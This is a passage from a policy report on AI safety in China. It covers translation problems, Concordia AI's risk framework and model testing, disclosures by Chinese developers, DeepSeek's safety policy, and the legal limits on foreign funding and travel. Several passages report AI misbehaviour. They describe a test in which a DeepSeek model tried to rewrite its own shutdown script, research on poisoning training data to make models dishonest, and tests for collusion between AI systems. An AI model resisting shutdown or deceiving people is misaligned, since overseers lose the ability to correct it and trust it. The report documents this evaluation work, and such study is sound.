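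The article does show that people with access to the government knew the main Western arguments by 2021 and thought them worth repeating to a Chinese policy audience. Since then, some Chinese scholars have moved from summary to criticism. In the Fudan University paper *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) weighs several proposed remedies and says that people often consider one of them, Bengio's "scientist AI", too idealistic.

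### Chinese documents in English

Four services supply much of what English speakers read about Chinese AI policy. Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese articles and reports in his newsletter ChinAI. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, publishes translations and asks specialists to comment on them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates standards in full. The newsletter AI Safety in China selects news relevant to frontier risk and compares official wording over time. *AI Safety in China #20*, for instance, reported that the government first spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI at the Politburo session of April 2025.

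These sources help an advocate find out what China already requires and avoid asking for it again. They can also show that a request rests on a wrong idea of what Beijing wants. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the April session, for example, saw China's strategy as a plan to win through widespread use of AI, rather than the race to build AGI that many Americans assume. For a government with that aim, a request for safeguards on the systems it is about to deploy is more relevant than a request for both countries to stop racing.

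In 2025 Ding concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed, with much of the focus on hallucinations. While translating a longer CAICT report for ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he found that he had missed detailed tests of models that write code, and he corrected his reading. In July 2025 CAICT had examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

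Anyone who relied on Ding's first reading would have urged CAICT to test for more than false statements. Given the correction, a foreign advocate might do better to ask CAICT to name the models it tests, since ChinAI notes that it anonymises most of its results. Naming them would put pressure on their developers, which may be why CAICT usually doesn't. Even on the corrected reading, the tests did not cover loss of control.

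Full translations take time. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) gives dates for several standards documents, and the translation of the final generative AI standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), carries its own:

| Document | Public in Chinese | CSET's English version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document on generative AI | February 2024 | April 2024 | 5 weeks |
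| First draft of the national standard based on it | May 2024 | December 2024 | Over 6 months |
| Draft standard on labelling training data | April 2024 | October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
| National guidelines for AI standards | July 2024 | October 2025 | 15 months |
| Final national standard on generative AI | June 2025 | May 2026 | 11 months |

The first two rows matter for catastrophic risk because the draft standard left out the long-term dangers that the technical document had named. Someone who depended on CSET's translations could read the technical document in April 2024 but not the draft standard until December. The data-labelling draft was already obsolete when CSET's translation appeared, because China had issued a final version six months earlier.

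Machine translation has made such delays less serious for anyone who knows which document to look for. But readers can't use it to determine which of several drafts is in force, or what an ambiguous word in the document means.

### How a content rule becomes a safety rule

The word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, causes the most trouble in short quotations. For example, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) states that a provider "must carry out safety assessments item by item" before applying to launch a service. An American reader could easily conclude that China makes developers test for catastrophic risks before release, which is what many safety advocates want from their own governments.

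The appendix defines the 31 risks that the provider has to assess and groups them into five classes. The first is content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not include loss of control or biological weapons.

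The test confirms this. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack. In context, the sentence means a provider must check that its chatbot seldom produces banned or harmful content.

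Translators can't solve this by always choosing the other word. TC260's own English title for the draft uses "security", but CSET chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks. Both choices are defensible, but an English reader couldn't tell from either word that the document is largely about content. ChinAI writes "safety/security", so its readers can at least see that the choice of word is open to question.

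The opposite mistake is to read every mention of *anquan* as a reference to censorship. After the Party's Third Plenum called for AI supervision in July 2024, the *People's Daily* published an article urging research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan considers this use of the word close to the Western meaning. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Party had mostly used the word for ideological and content security in the past, and that the newer sense had emerged only within the previous year.

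Specialists still disagree about particular texts. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 had contributed to the generative AI standard, so they probably understood the word as the Party does, with political security first. Colville's point is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle what the companies meant, because a developer can censor its chatbot to comply with the law and also test for dangerous abilities. Readers would need to see a company's actual tests to know whether it does.

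The names of institutions can also change in translation. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but DigiChina points out that its Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". When the association first appeared, its website was only in English, and DigiChina found few references to it on Chinese social media.

### What outsiders can't easily read

Chinese and Western experts mostly talk on different platforms. Much of the Chinese discussion takes place on WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which few foreigners use, and China blocks X, YouTube and Google. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that many researchers, especially younger ones, follow the debate on X anyway. Chinese experts therefore probably know more about the Western argument than Western experts know about the Chinese one.

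Some Chinese sources have become harder to reach. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. CSET reports that China's standards body now often waits months to release the full text of a new generative AI standard. Two standards that it completed in April 2025, on data labelling and training data, could still not be found in full that December.

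Other documents never become public, including the internal reports (*neican*) that Chinese scholars and think tanks send to officials and the drafts that ministries exchange. Huang or Gao may have given officials a sharper warning than the one they published, or none at all. So a foreign researcher who doesn't find an idea in public documents can't conclude that nobody in government has considered it.

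Few outsiders have both the Chinese and the technical knowledge to use what is available. Huang and Gao's article shows why both matter. It describes a network that would hold an AI's moral values. The natural English translation is "value network", but in machine learning that term already means a network that estimates how much reward to expect. A translator without technical training could miss the difference, and engineers who don't read Chinese would not notice the mistake.

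The shortage affects even established services. When Ding published the main points of CAICT's long safety report in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he asked for volunteers to help translate the rest. When he published the later issue on CAICT's tests, he had got through only half of a 40-page document.

Even a complete set of translations would not show how officials apply the rules. Before visiting Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan thought the CAC had become much more accommodating towards AI companies, because it had softened its generative AI regulation. Entrepreneurs there told him the agency was still constantly testing their models and changing, every day or week, what counted as unacceptable content. He told Colville that this had changed his view. Travel can correct an outsider's impressions, as long as both countries grant visas and people feel able to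 speak.

### Importing effective altruism

Western effective altruists funded or organised much of the early work on AI safety, and some hoped to spread their movement to China along with it. Others thought this would do more harm than good. They argued mainly in forum posts, which are individual testimony, often anonymous, and do not show what Chinese people in general think.

The earliest influential warning came from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had lived in China for almost a year. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) argued that a first mass campaign is hard to undo, because a bad translation or a clumsy slogan can permanently shape a movement's reputation. In China, such a campaign might also attract the censors. One of Todd's examples was 生存危机, a possible translation of "existential risk", which closely resembles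 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* video games. Todd advised advocates to start by making personal contact with a few experts, who could create something suited to China instead of a copy.

The advice seems to have had an effect. A commenter in *Question about contacting EAs in China* wrote, perhaps sarcastically, that Todd's caution had delayed most translation "for many years" and made him the movement's most influential China expert. Another forum user, who wanted to start a national group in China, was more optimistic than Todd and predicted in *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group* that many Chinese citizens and educators would be willing to support the cause.

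The harshest criticism appeared in May 2023 in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong unconnected with the newsletter. Its author, who works in China and uses the name Lao Mein, called effective altruism a "toxic brand" there and blamed the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein guessed that only 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriate effective altruists, and wanted the field to drop its association with the movement. Lao Mein argued that generous salaries for technical research would give the field status, and that the government would listen once Chinese experts took it seriously. The post cites no survey or Chinese source for its claim about altruism, though Lao Mein promised a later post with citations.

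The replies offered other explanations. One reader thought many Chinese families remembered being cheated by people who claimed to act for the common good, and that most would not object to altruists who claimed no moral authority. Another blamed the language barrier almost entirely and expected a Chinese audience to be about as receptive as a Western one once someone presented the arguments competently. Lao Mein answered that no sensible politician would trust a ten-minute argument from abroad over the country's own experts. Someone else pointed out that prominent Chinese scientists had just signed the statement on extinction risk.

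Duff's findings, three years later, support the reader who blamed language, at least on AI risk. Once Chinese outlets had translated or summarised the four essays, many readers took them seriously. But the outlets adapted the essays for a local audience, much as Todd had recommended, and none of them requires the reader to become an altruist. Lao Mein may therefore be right that the brand repels people. If so, the problem is easy to avoid, because a Chinese engineer can worry about losing control of a model without having heard of the movement.

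## What can safety organisations inside China change?

Safety organisations inside China can test Chinese models, write guidance with the companies that build them, and stay in touch with those companies for years. Concordia AI, the best-known independent one, does all of this. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that refers to red lines from a framework Concordia had helped to write. This is the clearest sign yet that such an organisation can influence a leading developer. Most other safety measures that Chinese developers took in 2026 probably owed more to their commercial interests and to fear of AI-driven hacking than to safety organisations.

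### Concordia AI

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes Concordia as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise". Concordia wrote it with Zhipu, now also called Z.ai. China has no national legal category called "social enterprise", and organisations that use the name may register as companies or nonprofits. The description doesn't mention Concordia's income, owners or funders, which matter because an organisation that judges AI companies is less independent if it needs their fees.

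Concordia's chief executive is Brian Tse. In spring 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that seven people would join over the following months to work in areas including research, events and model testing. The newsletter didn't give the total number of staff.

Much of Concordia's advice goes to foreigners. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Tse gave its first edition to people at the British government's 2023 summit, and that Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it. The five it names, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, are all Western. Kwan Yee Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This work helps outsiders understand China but doesn't by itself change any Chinese decision.

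Concordia's meetings have a better chance of doing so. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, it held a safety forum with Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also ran a workshop there with FAR.AI on open-weight models. Earlier that year, it co-hosted a Track II workshop in Munich on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI, with two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups.

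Concordia publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports as well as its newsletter. It has an interest in showing that the field is growing and that its own work matters, so its counts and judgements deserve the same scrutiny as a company's.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. A developer who follows it goes through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks and governing the whole process.

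The thresholds are of two kinds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The results of the tests place a model in one of three zones. Tse and colleagues adapted the responses for open-weight models:

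| Zone | Response for models in general | Response for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and control who can use the model | Restrict the release or carry it out in stages |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone the release |

Open-weight models needed their own version because most yellow-zone measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, filter their requests and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights.

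Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. To set that level, a developer considers what a skilled attacker could do with the model, who could obtain it and where people would run it, then weighs these against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that finds software flaws might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, if defenders have repaired the flaws by then.

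They also recommend testing the model after trying to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would. Such safeguards are often fragile. Training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated advanced methods of making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo, though a user can still supply it in a document.

The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, so two companies with the same results could choose different zones, and nobody outside could overrule either. They also omit loss of control from the risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that openness worsens it. But they acknowledge that a developer can't force anyone to install a corrected version of an open model. That would be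 a serious problem if a published model turned out to resist shutdown.

No company appears to have adopted the whole framework so far. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it to test models, including for collusion between AI systems, and in its 2025 tests every model fell in the green or yellow zone. Three of the eight named contributors to the open-weight version came from Zhipu, but that document advises developers in general and doesn't commit Zhipu to following it. DeepSeek refers to the red lines.

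### Testing models by name

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests Chinese and Western models for risks of cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. The platform combines tests of dangerous abilities and tests of safeguards into a Risk Index for each area, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score lower than a less capable model with weak ones.

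*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from before 2026, reports that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the worst model so far, so they don't show that the typical model became more dangerous. The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in at least some.

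In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety from loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August, according to AI Safety in China, it announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from version 2.0's tests, unless Concordia also used them to rescore older models.

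According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia found in late November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. These guardrails are filters that a company runs on its own servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. The 40% figure therefore matters more for an open-weight model. The tests were artificial, though, and don't show how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

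### State-backed laboratories

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by Zeng Yi, has close ties to the state. In February 2026 it published a set of tests for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen of the paper's 21 authors also belong to a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. Beijing-AISI also released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, when it spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

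The Shanghai AI Laboratory does more technical work. In 2026 it expanded its tests with 17 complex hacking scenarios and found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuading people. It also found that contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects. The laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so unlike Concordia, it has a direct way to turn such findings into national standards.

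Concordia can be more open about its test results than CAICT. ChinAI reports that companies register for CAICT's safety assessments, and most of the published results are anonymous. Concordia can test any model that the public can use and publish the result with the model's name. Customers and journalists can then ask the company about it. But Concordia can't order a company to fix a model, and it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees.

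Concordia's independence also has limits. Its framework has more influence in China because a state-backed laboratory co-wrote it. It writes guidance with companies whose models it may later have to criticise and, like any organisation in China, it needs the government to tolerate its work. Publishing the DeepSeek result showed that Concordia could criticise a leading national company on safety, but criticising a government agency would be riskier.

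### More research, little independent money

Concordia's reports show a rapid increase in Chinese research on frontier AI safety. In its 2024 report, Concordia counted an average of six papers a month in the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following six. In its July 2026 report, it counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in 2024. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

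The long-term growth is large enough to be real, but the 58% rise since June 2025 is based on two single months, which may not be typical. The 2024 count covered papers with a substantial Chinese contribution that studied large models or AI for science, so it included work on watermarks and deepfakes as well as dangerous abilities. It included little research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A group counted as "key" if one of its researchers had a leading role in at least three relevant papers, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how many people work on safety full-time.

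According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent researchers have "basically no money" because the field gets little philanthropy and has few full-time jobs outside established institutions. Companies that sell safety services can earn an income, but only from work that customers will pay for.

Researchers at Tsinghua and the firm Yishan Data estimated that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donated money and goods in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, about $2 billion, but nobody has published how much of this went to AI safety. Companies gave 77% of the total and individuals 22%. If AI safety donations followed that pattern, much of the money would come from companies, perhaps including the developers whose models safety researchers want to test. Foreign grants could make researchers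 less dependent on these companies, but Chinese law restricts how foreign organisations can give them.

### What developers disclose

Chinese developers still publish few results from their own safety tests. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year.

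SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted models instead of companies. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the models had results published at or before launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The share is low partly because the count starts before most companies anywhere published such tests. Developers may also test privately, and the CAC requires many of them to assess their services, mainly for banned content.

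Pressure from regulators therefore doesn't explain why half the companies published anything. Reputation is a more likely motive, particularly for companies that want foreign users. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute rates developers, noted in December that Zhipu had shared more about its risk assessments than in the previous edition. The index may have encouraged this by drawing attention to the earlier gap in disclosure, though Zhipu had been signing international safety statements since 2024 and might have disclosed more anyway.

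### Zhipu, ByteDance and Moonshot

In August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model that had found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares it with the leading American models. Zhipu first let selected security partners test it under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

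Concordia may have contributed to this plan. It had held its workshop on open-weight models only weeks earlier, and it later used GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. But the framework it wrote with Zhipu didn't come out until November, so it described what Zhipu was already doing rather than causing it. Zhipu also had Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an example.

Self-interest is the most likely explanation for Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that the company said GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, and it advertised how powerful the model was. But customers sometimes want fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, for example, had used Zhipu's previous model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American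 models blocked its requests.

In October 2026 ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed, set up a department to work on alignment and prepare for dangerous AI abilities, including helping with biological and nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) calls it the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Seed also began recruiting ten researchers worldwide (The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026)).

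Part of the department is ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team, which Concordia had already listed among China's key safety groups in 2024. The new elements are the direct line to Seed's leadership, the wider remit and the extra researchers.

The internal email announcing the department cites the growing abilities and autonomy of Seed's models as the reason for creating it. This is plausible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can harm a customer and embarrass the company. Chinese regulators had also issued guidelines on agents in May, which gave ByteDance another reason to act. There is no sign that a safety organisation asked for the department, but Seed plans to work more with outside evaluators, which could give Concordia earlier access to Seed's models.

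Later that month Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, said that it had reduced the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. It planned to publish the model's weights (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). Attackers would find the ability hard to restore if Moonshot kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data, but they could probably undo the change easily if it only trained the model to refuse.

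Regulators are a more plausible cause at Moonshot than at Zhipu or ByteDance, though the evidence is mostly timing. The minister of state security warned about AI-driven hacking in September, and China introduced export controls on AI in October. Moonshot was about to release a powerful model to anyone who wanted it, including foreign hackers, so it had good reason to reassure the authorities first. It also had its reputation to protect. No evidence connects the decision to a safety organisation.

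### DeepSeek's policy

Before December 2026, leading Chinese companies had published nothing equivalent to Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the American evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own safety policy, covering cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

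DeepSeek will compare each new model with its competitors in all four areas, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*:

- At level 1, the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish the weights after ordinary safety tests.
- At level 2, it equals or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must also check it against the red lines, apply safeguards and obtain the approval of an ethics committee.
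- At level 3, it equals or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek also has to show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines before it publishes the weights.

DeepSeek will test every model it intends to publish, and will run those tests without the guardrails on its servers. Approval for the online service doesn't count as approval to publish the weights. Both rules address the weakness that Concordia's shutdown test exposed. But the test came only about a week before the policy, and DeepSeek had already set up its committee by the time it published the summary, so the test probably didn't prompt the policy.

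Concordia had more influence on the content. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's three levels also resemble the advice of Tse and colleagues, who want the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. Without Concordia, DeepSeek could have borrowed similar ideas from Western companies, but a Chinese framework with a state-backed co-author was probably easier to cite, which is an advantage a foreign organisation can't offer.

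Regulation may explain why DeepSeek wrote a policy at all. The policy covers almost the same four areas as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its title uses the code's term for them, "systemic" risks. The committee must have at least seven members, the same minimum as in the Chinese government's 2023 rules on the ethical review of research. Xi's speech in July had also made loss of control safer for a Chinese company to discuss. Most likely, regulation and DeepSeek's growing abilities created the need for a policy, and Concordia helped supply the wording.

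The policy could still be weak in practice. Because DeepSeek defines the levels by comparison with other models, a dangerous model could count as level 1 if a competitor had already published a stronger one. Tse and colleagues warn that several releases can together create a large risk even if each seems acceptable alone. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts attend only if the company invites them. Liu doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

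## What do Chinese and Western rules allow outsiders to do?

A foreign foundation can legally pay for AI safety work in China, but it must first register with the police or have a Chinese partner file the project with them. The Western grants on public record mostly pay for work outside mainland China. People on both sides can discuss published research freely. It is much harder to share unpublished technology or to invite engineers from China's leading AI companies to travel abroad.

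### The overseas NGO law

The main rule on foreign money is China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations (NGOs). The legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. It took effect in January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the law and administers it, so overseas NGOs deal with the police instead of the civil affairs office they might expect.

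ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, publishes the text in Chinese and English. The law covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, which includes Hong Kong, but not foreign companies. A nonprofit can work legally in two ways:

| | Representative office | Temporary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A lasting presence | A project of up to one year |
| Chinese sponsor | A supervising body on an official list | A partner, such as a state agency, public institution or social organisation |
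| Police procedure | Registration, with a decision within 60 days | The partner files at least 15 days in advance |
| Money | Goes through the office's declared bank account | Goes through the partner's account, with separate books |
| Reporting | A plan and an audited report every year | A written report within 30 days of the end |

Finding a supervising body is usually the harder requirement. According to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*, the body must be a government or government-affiliated organisation that the police have approved for this role. It has to comment on the NGO's yearly plans and reports and help the police investigate any violations. An agency that agrees takes on work and political risk for a foreign NGO's project, so it needs its own reason to want it.

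An overseas NGO without an office or a filing may not openly or covertly fund anyone in mainland China to carry out activities there. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a guide written before the law took effect, warned that the law could cover even funding or working with a single individual.

The ban also applies to the recipient. A Chinese group that knowingly takes money from an unregistered NGO can lose the money. The police can inspect the group's bank accounts and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. The foreign funder risks a five-year ban from working in China, but its staff are probably abroad, so a paperwork mistake is riskier for the Chinese group.

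Even a registered NGO may not carry out or fund "political activities", a term the law leaves undefined. The permitted fields include science and technology, which easily covers a project on testing models for dangerous abilities but almost certainly not a public campaign for an AI law. It is less clear whether an NGO could fund a professor who will use the research to advise the CAC on new rules. Chinese professors routinely give such advice, but the police could treat it as political if the money is foreign. The law allows up to 15 days' detention for political activities, and the ministry can put the NGO on a list of unwelcome organisations.

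Universities have more freedom. Foreign schools, academic organisations and institutes for natural science or engineering follow separate state rules when they work with Chinese counterparts, although the ban on political activities still applies to them. A joint project between computer scientists at Oxford and Tsinghua can therefore avoid the ordinary NGO procedure, but a think tank such as Carnegie probably can't rely on this exception.

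### Funding a workshop in Beijing

Suppose a foundation in California wants to spend $100,000 on a workshop in Beijing, on 1 and 2 March 2027, where Chinese and foreign researchers would compare tests of whether a model resists shutdown. Opening an office for a two-day event would make no sense, so the foundation needs a Chinese partner and a filing for a temporary activity.

Concordia AI has the right expertise but may be registered as a company, and the law's list of eligible partners includes public universities but not companies. If Tsinghua, a public university, agreed, it could file the paperwork for the workshop and ask Concordia to help with the programme. It could probably also pay Concordia from the budget if its agreement with the foundation provided for that.

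Tsinghua would first get any internal and official approvals it needs for an international event. By 14 February it would file the approvals with the local police, with proof of the foundation's legal status, the written agreement, the purpose and dates, the budget and the source of the money. The foundation would then send the $100,000 to a Tsinghua account, and the university would keep separate books for it. By 1 April the two sides would report to the police on what they had done and spent.

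A university with an international office can meet these requirements without much difficulty. The main constraint is that Tsinghua can refuse, or agree only if the foundation drops a session. The police can also stop the workshop if they decide it breaks the ban on political activity. A session on test methods should be safe, but one that ended with a joint demand to the Chinese government would put the partner in a difficult position.

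If the foundation wanted to hold the workshop every year, its partner could file again each time, since a filing lasts at most a year. ChinaFile found that by January 2019 a fair number of foreign NGOs had kept programmes going this way. Refiling suits a series of meetings better than a research group, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job wants to know that the salary will continue.

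The foundation could also hold the workshop in Singapore and pay for the Chinese participants' flights. The NGO law governs activities in mainland China, so this would avoid most of the procedure. But the participants would need permission to travel, and some can no longer count on getting it.

### What Western funders disclose

Public grant records confirm that some Western money supports AI safety work related to China, but the sums are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) records $252,000 for an Oxford University group that studies the global risks of US-China competition, especially those from AI. The Packard Foundation's two grants for IDAIS are similar in size.

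| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | CSET, Washington | $55 million | 2019 | Founding a centre that studies technology and security, including in China |
| Future of Life Institute | Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | 2023 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

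The last three grants total $702,000. CSET received far more, but it mainly informs American policymakers, and nobody has published how much of its grant money paid for work on China. All the recipients are outside mainland China. The IDAIS grants could help pay for meetings there, but the records don't break down the money by country.

A full count is impossible from these records. FAR.AI handled the Safe AI Forum's money until the two separated, which *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May. A search for early grants under the forum's name could therefore miss money that went to FAR.AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, avoids this problem by listing both the project and the charity that receives the money. But it lists recommendations rather than payments, and the newest may be missing.

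American tax returns don't show which Chinese groups receive grants. A public charity reports its foreign grants by region, such as East Asia and the Pacific, and the public form omits the recipients' names. This protects recipients in dangerous places, and a Chinese safety researcher might well prefer it. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether Western funders give nothing to groups in mainland China or give without disclosing it. The law makes it quite plausible that they give nothing, especially to groups registered as companies.

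Even when it is legal, hiding a grant to protect a Chinese researcher from suspicion in China gives critics abroad a reason to suspect the funder.

### Espionage law and travel permits

A foreign researcher in China can get into legal trouble for seeking information, even without spending any money. The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers state secrets and also documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", and it doesn't define those interests. A good safety evaluator would ask a Chinese developer how it protects its model weights and how well its unreleased model can hack, and the law could cover either answer.

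The local staff of foreign organisations are the most exposed. In March 2023, before the revised law took effect, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The case didn't concern AI, but it gave anyone in China who gathers information for foreigners a reason to be careful. That summer the Ministry of State Security opened a public WeChat account and called on all of society to help catch spies.

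The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the American government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Anyone who went anyway had to report the trip beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met.

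The limits have since become stricter. Bloomberg's anonymous sources, cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), say China has restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission for even short trips abroad. The government plans to extend the restrictions to more people.

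These restrictions seem to affect mainly people who build models. Security scholars from Tsinghua still met their American counterparts in Munich in February 2026, after the restrictions on company staff reportedly began. IDAIS already had trouble reaching leading developers before 2026, and the restrictions make this harder to fix. Organisers who want engineers to attend may have to hold more meetings in China, where the NGO law applies.

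New border rules give the Chinese government a clearer legal basis for stopping people from leaving the country. Since 15 September 2026, it can bar a citizen who has endangered national security while abroad from leaving China again for six months to three years, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It can also stop people from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. The CAC said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. Even if that is true, an engineer who is unsure whether answering a technical question counts as an export has good reason to answer vaguely.

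### China's AI export controls

On 16 October 2026, China announced draft export controls on AI, on which the public could comment until 15 November. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A temporary requirement to register before exporting began immediately and will last until the final list takes effect, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

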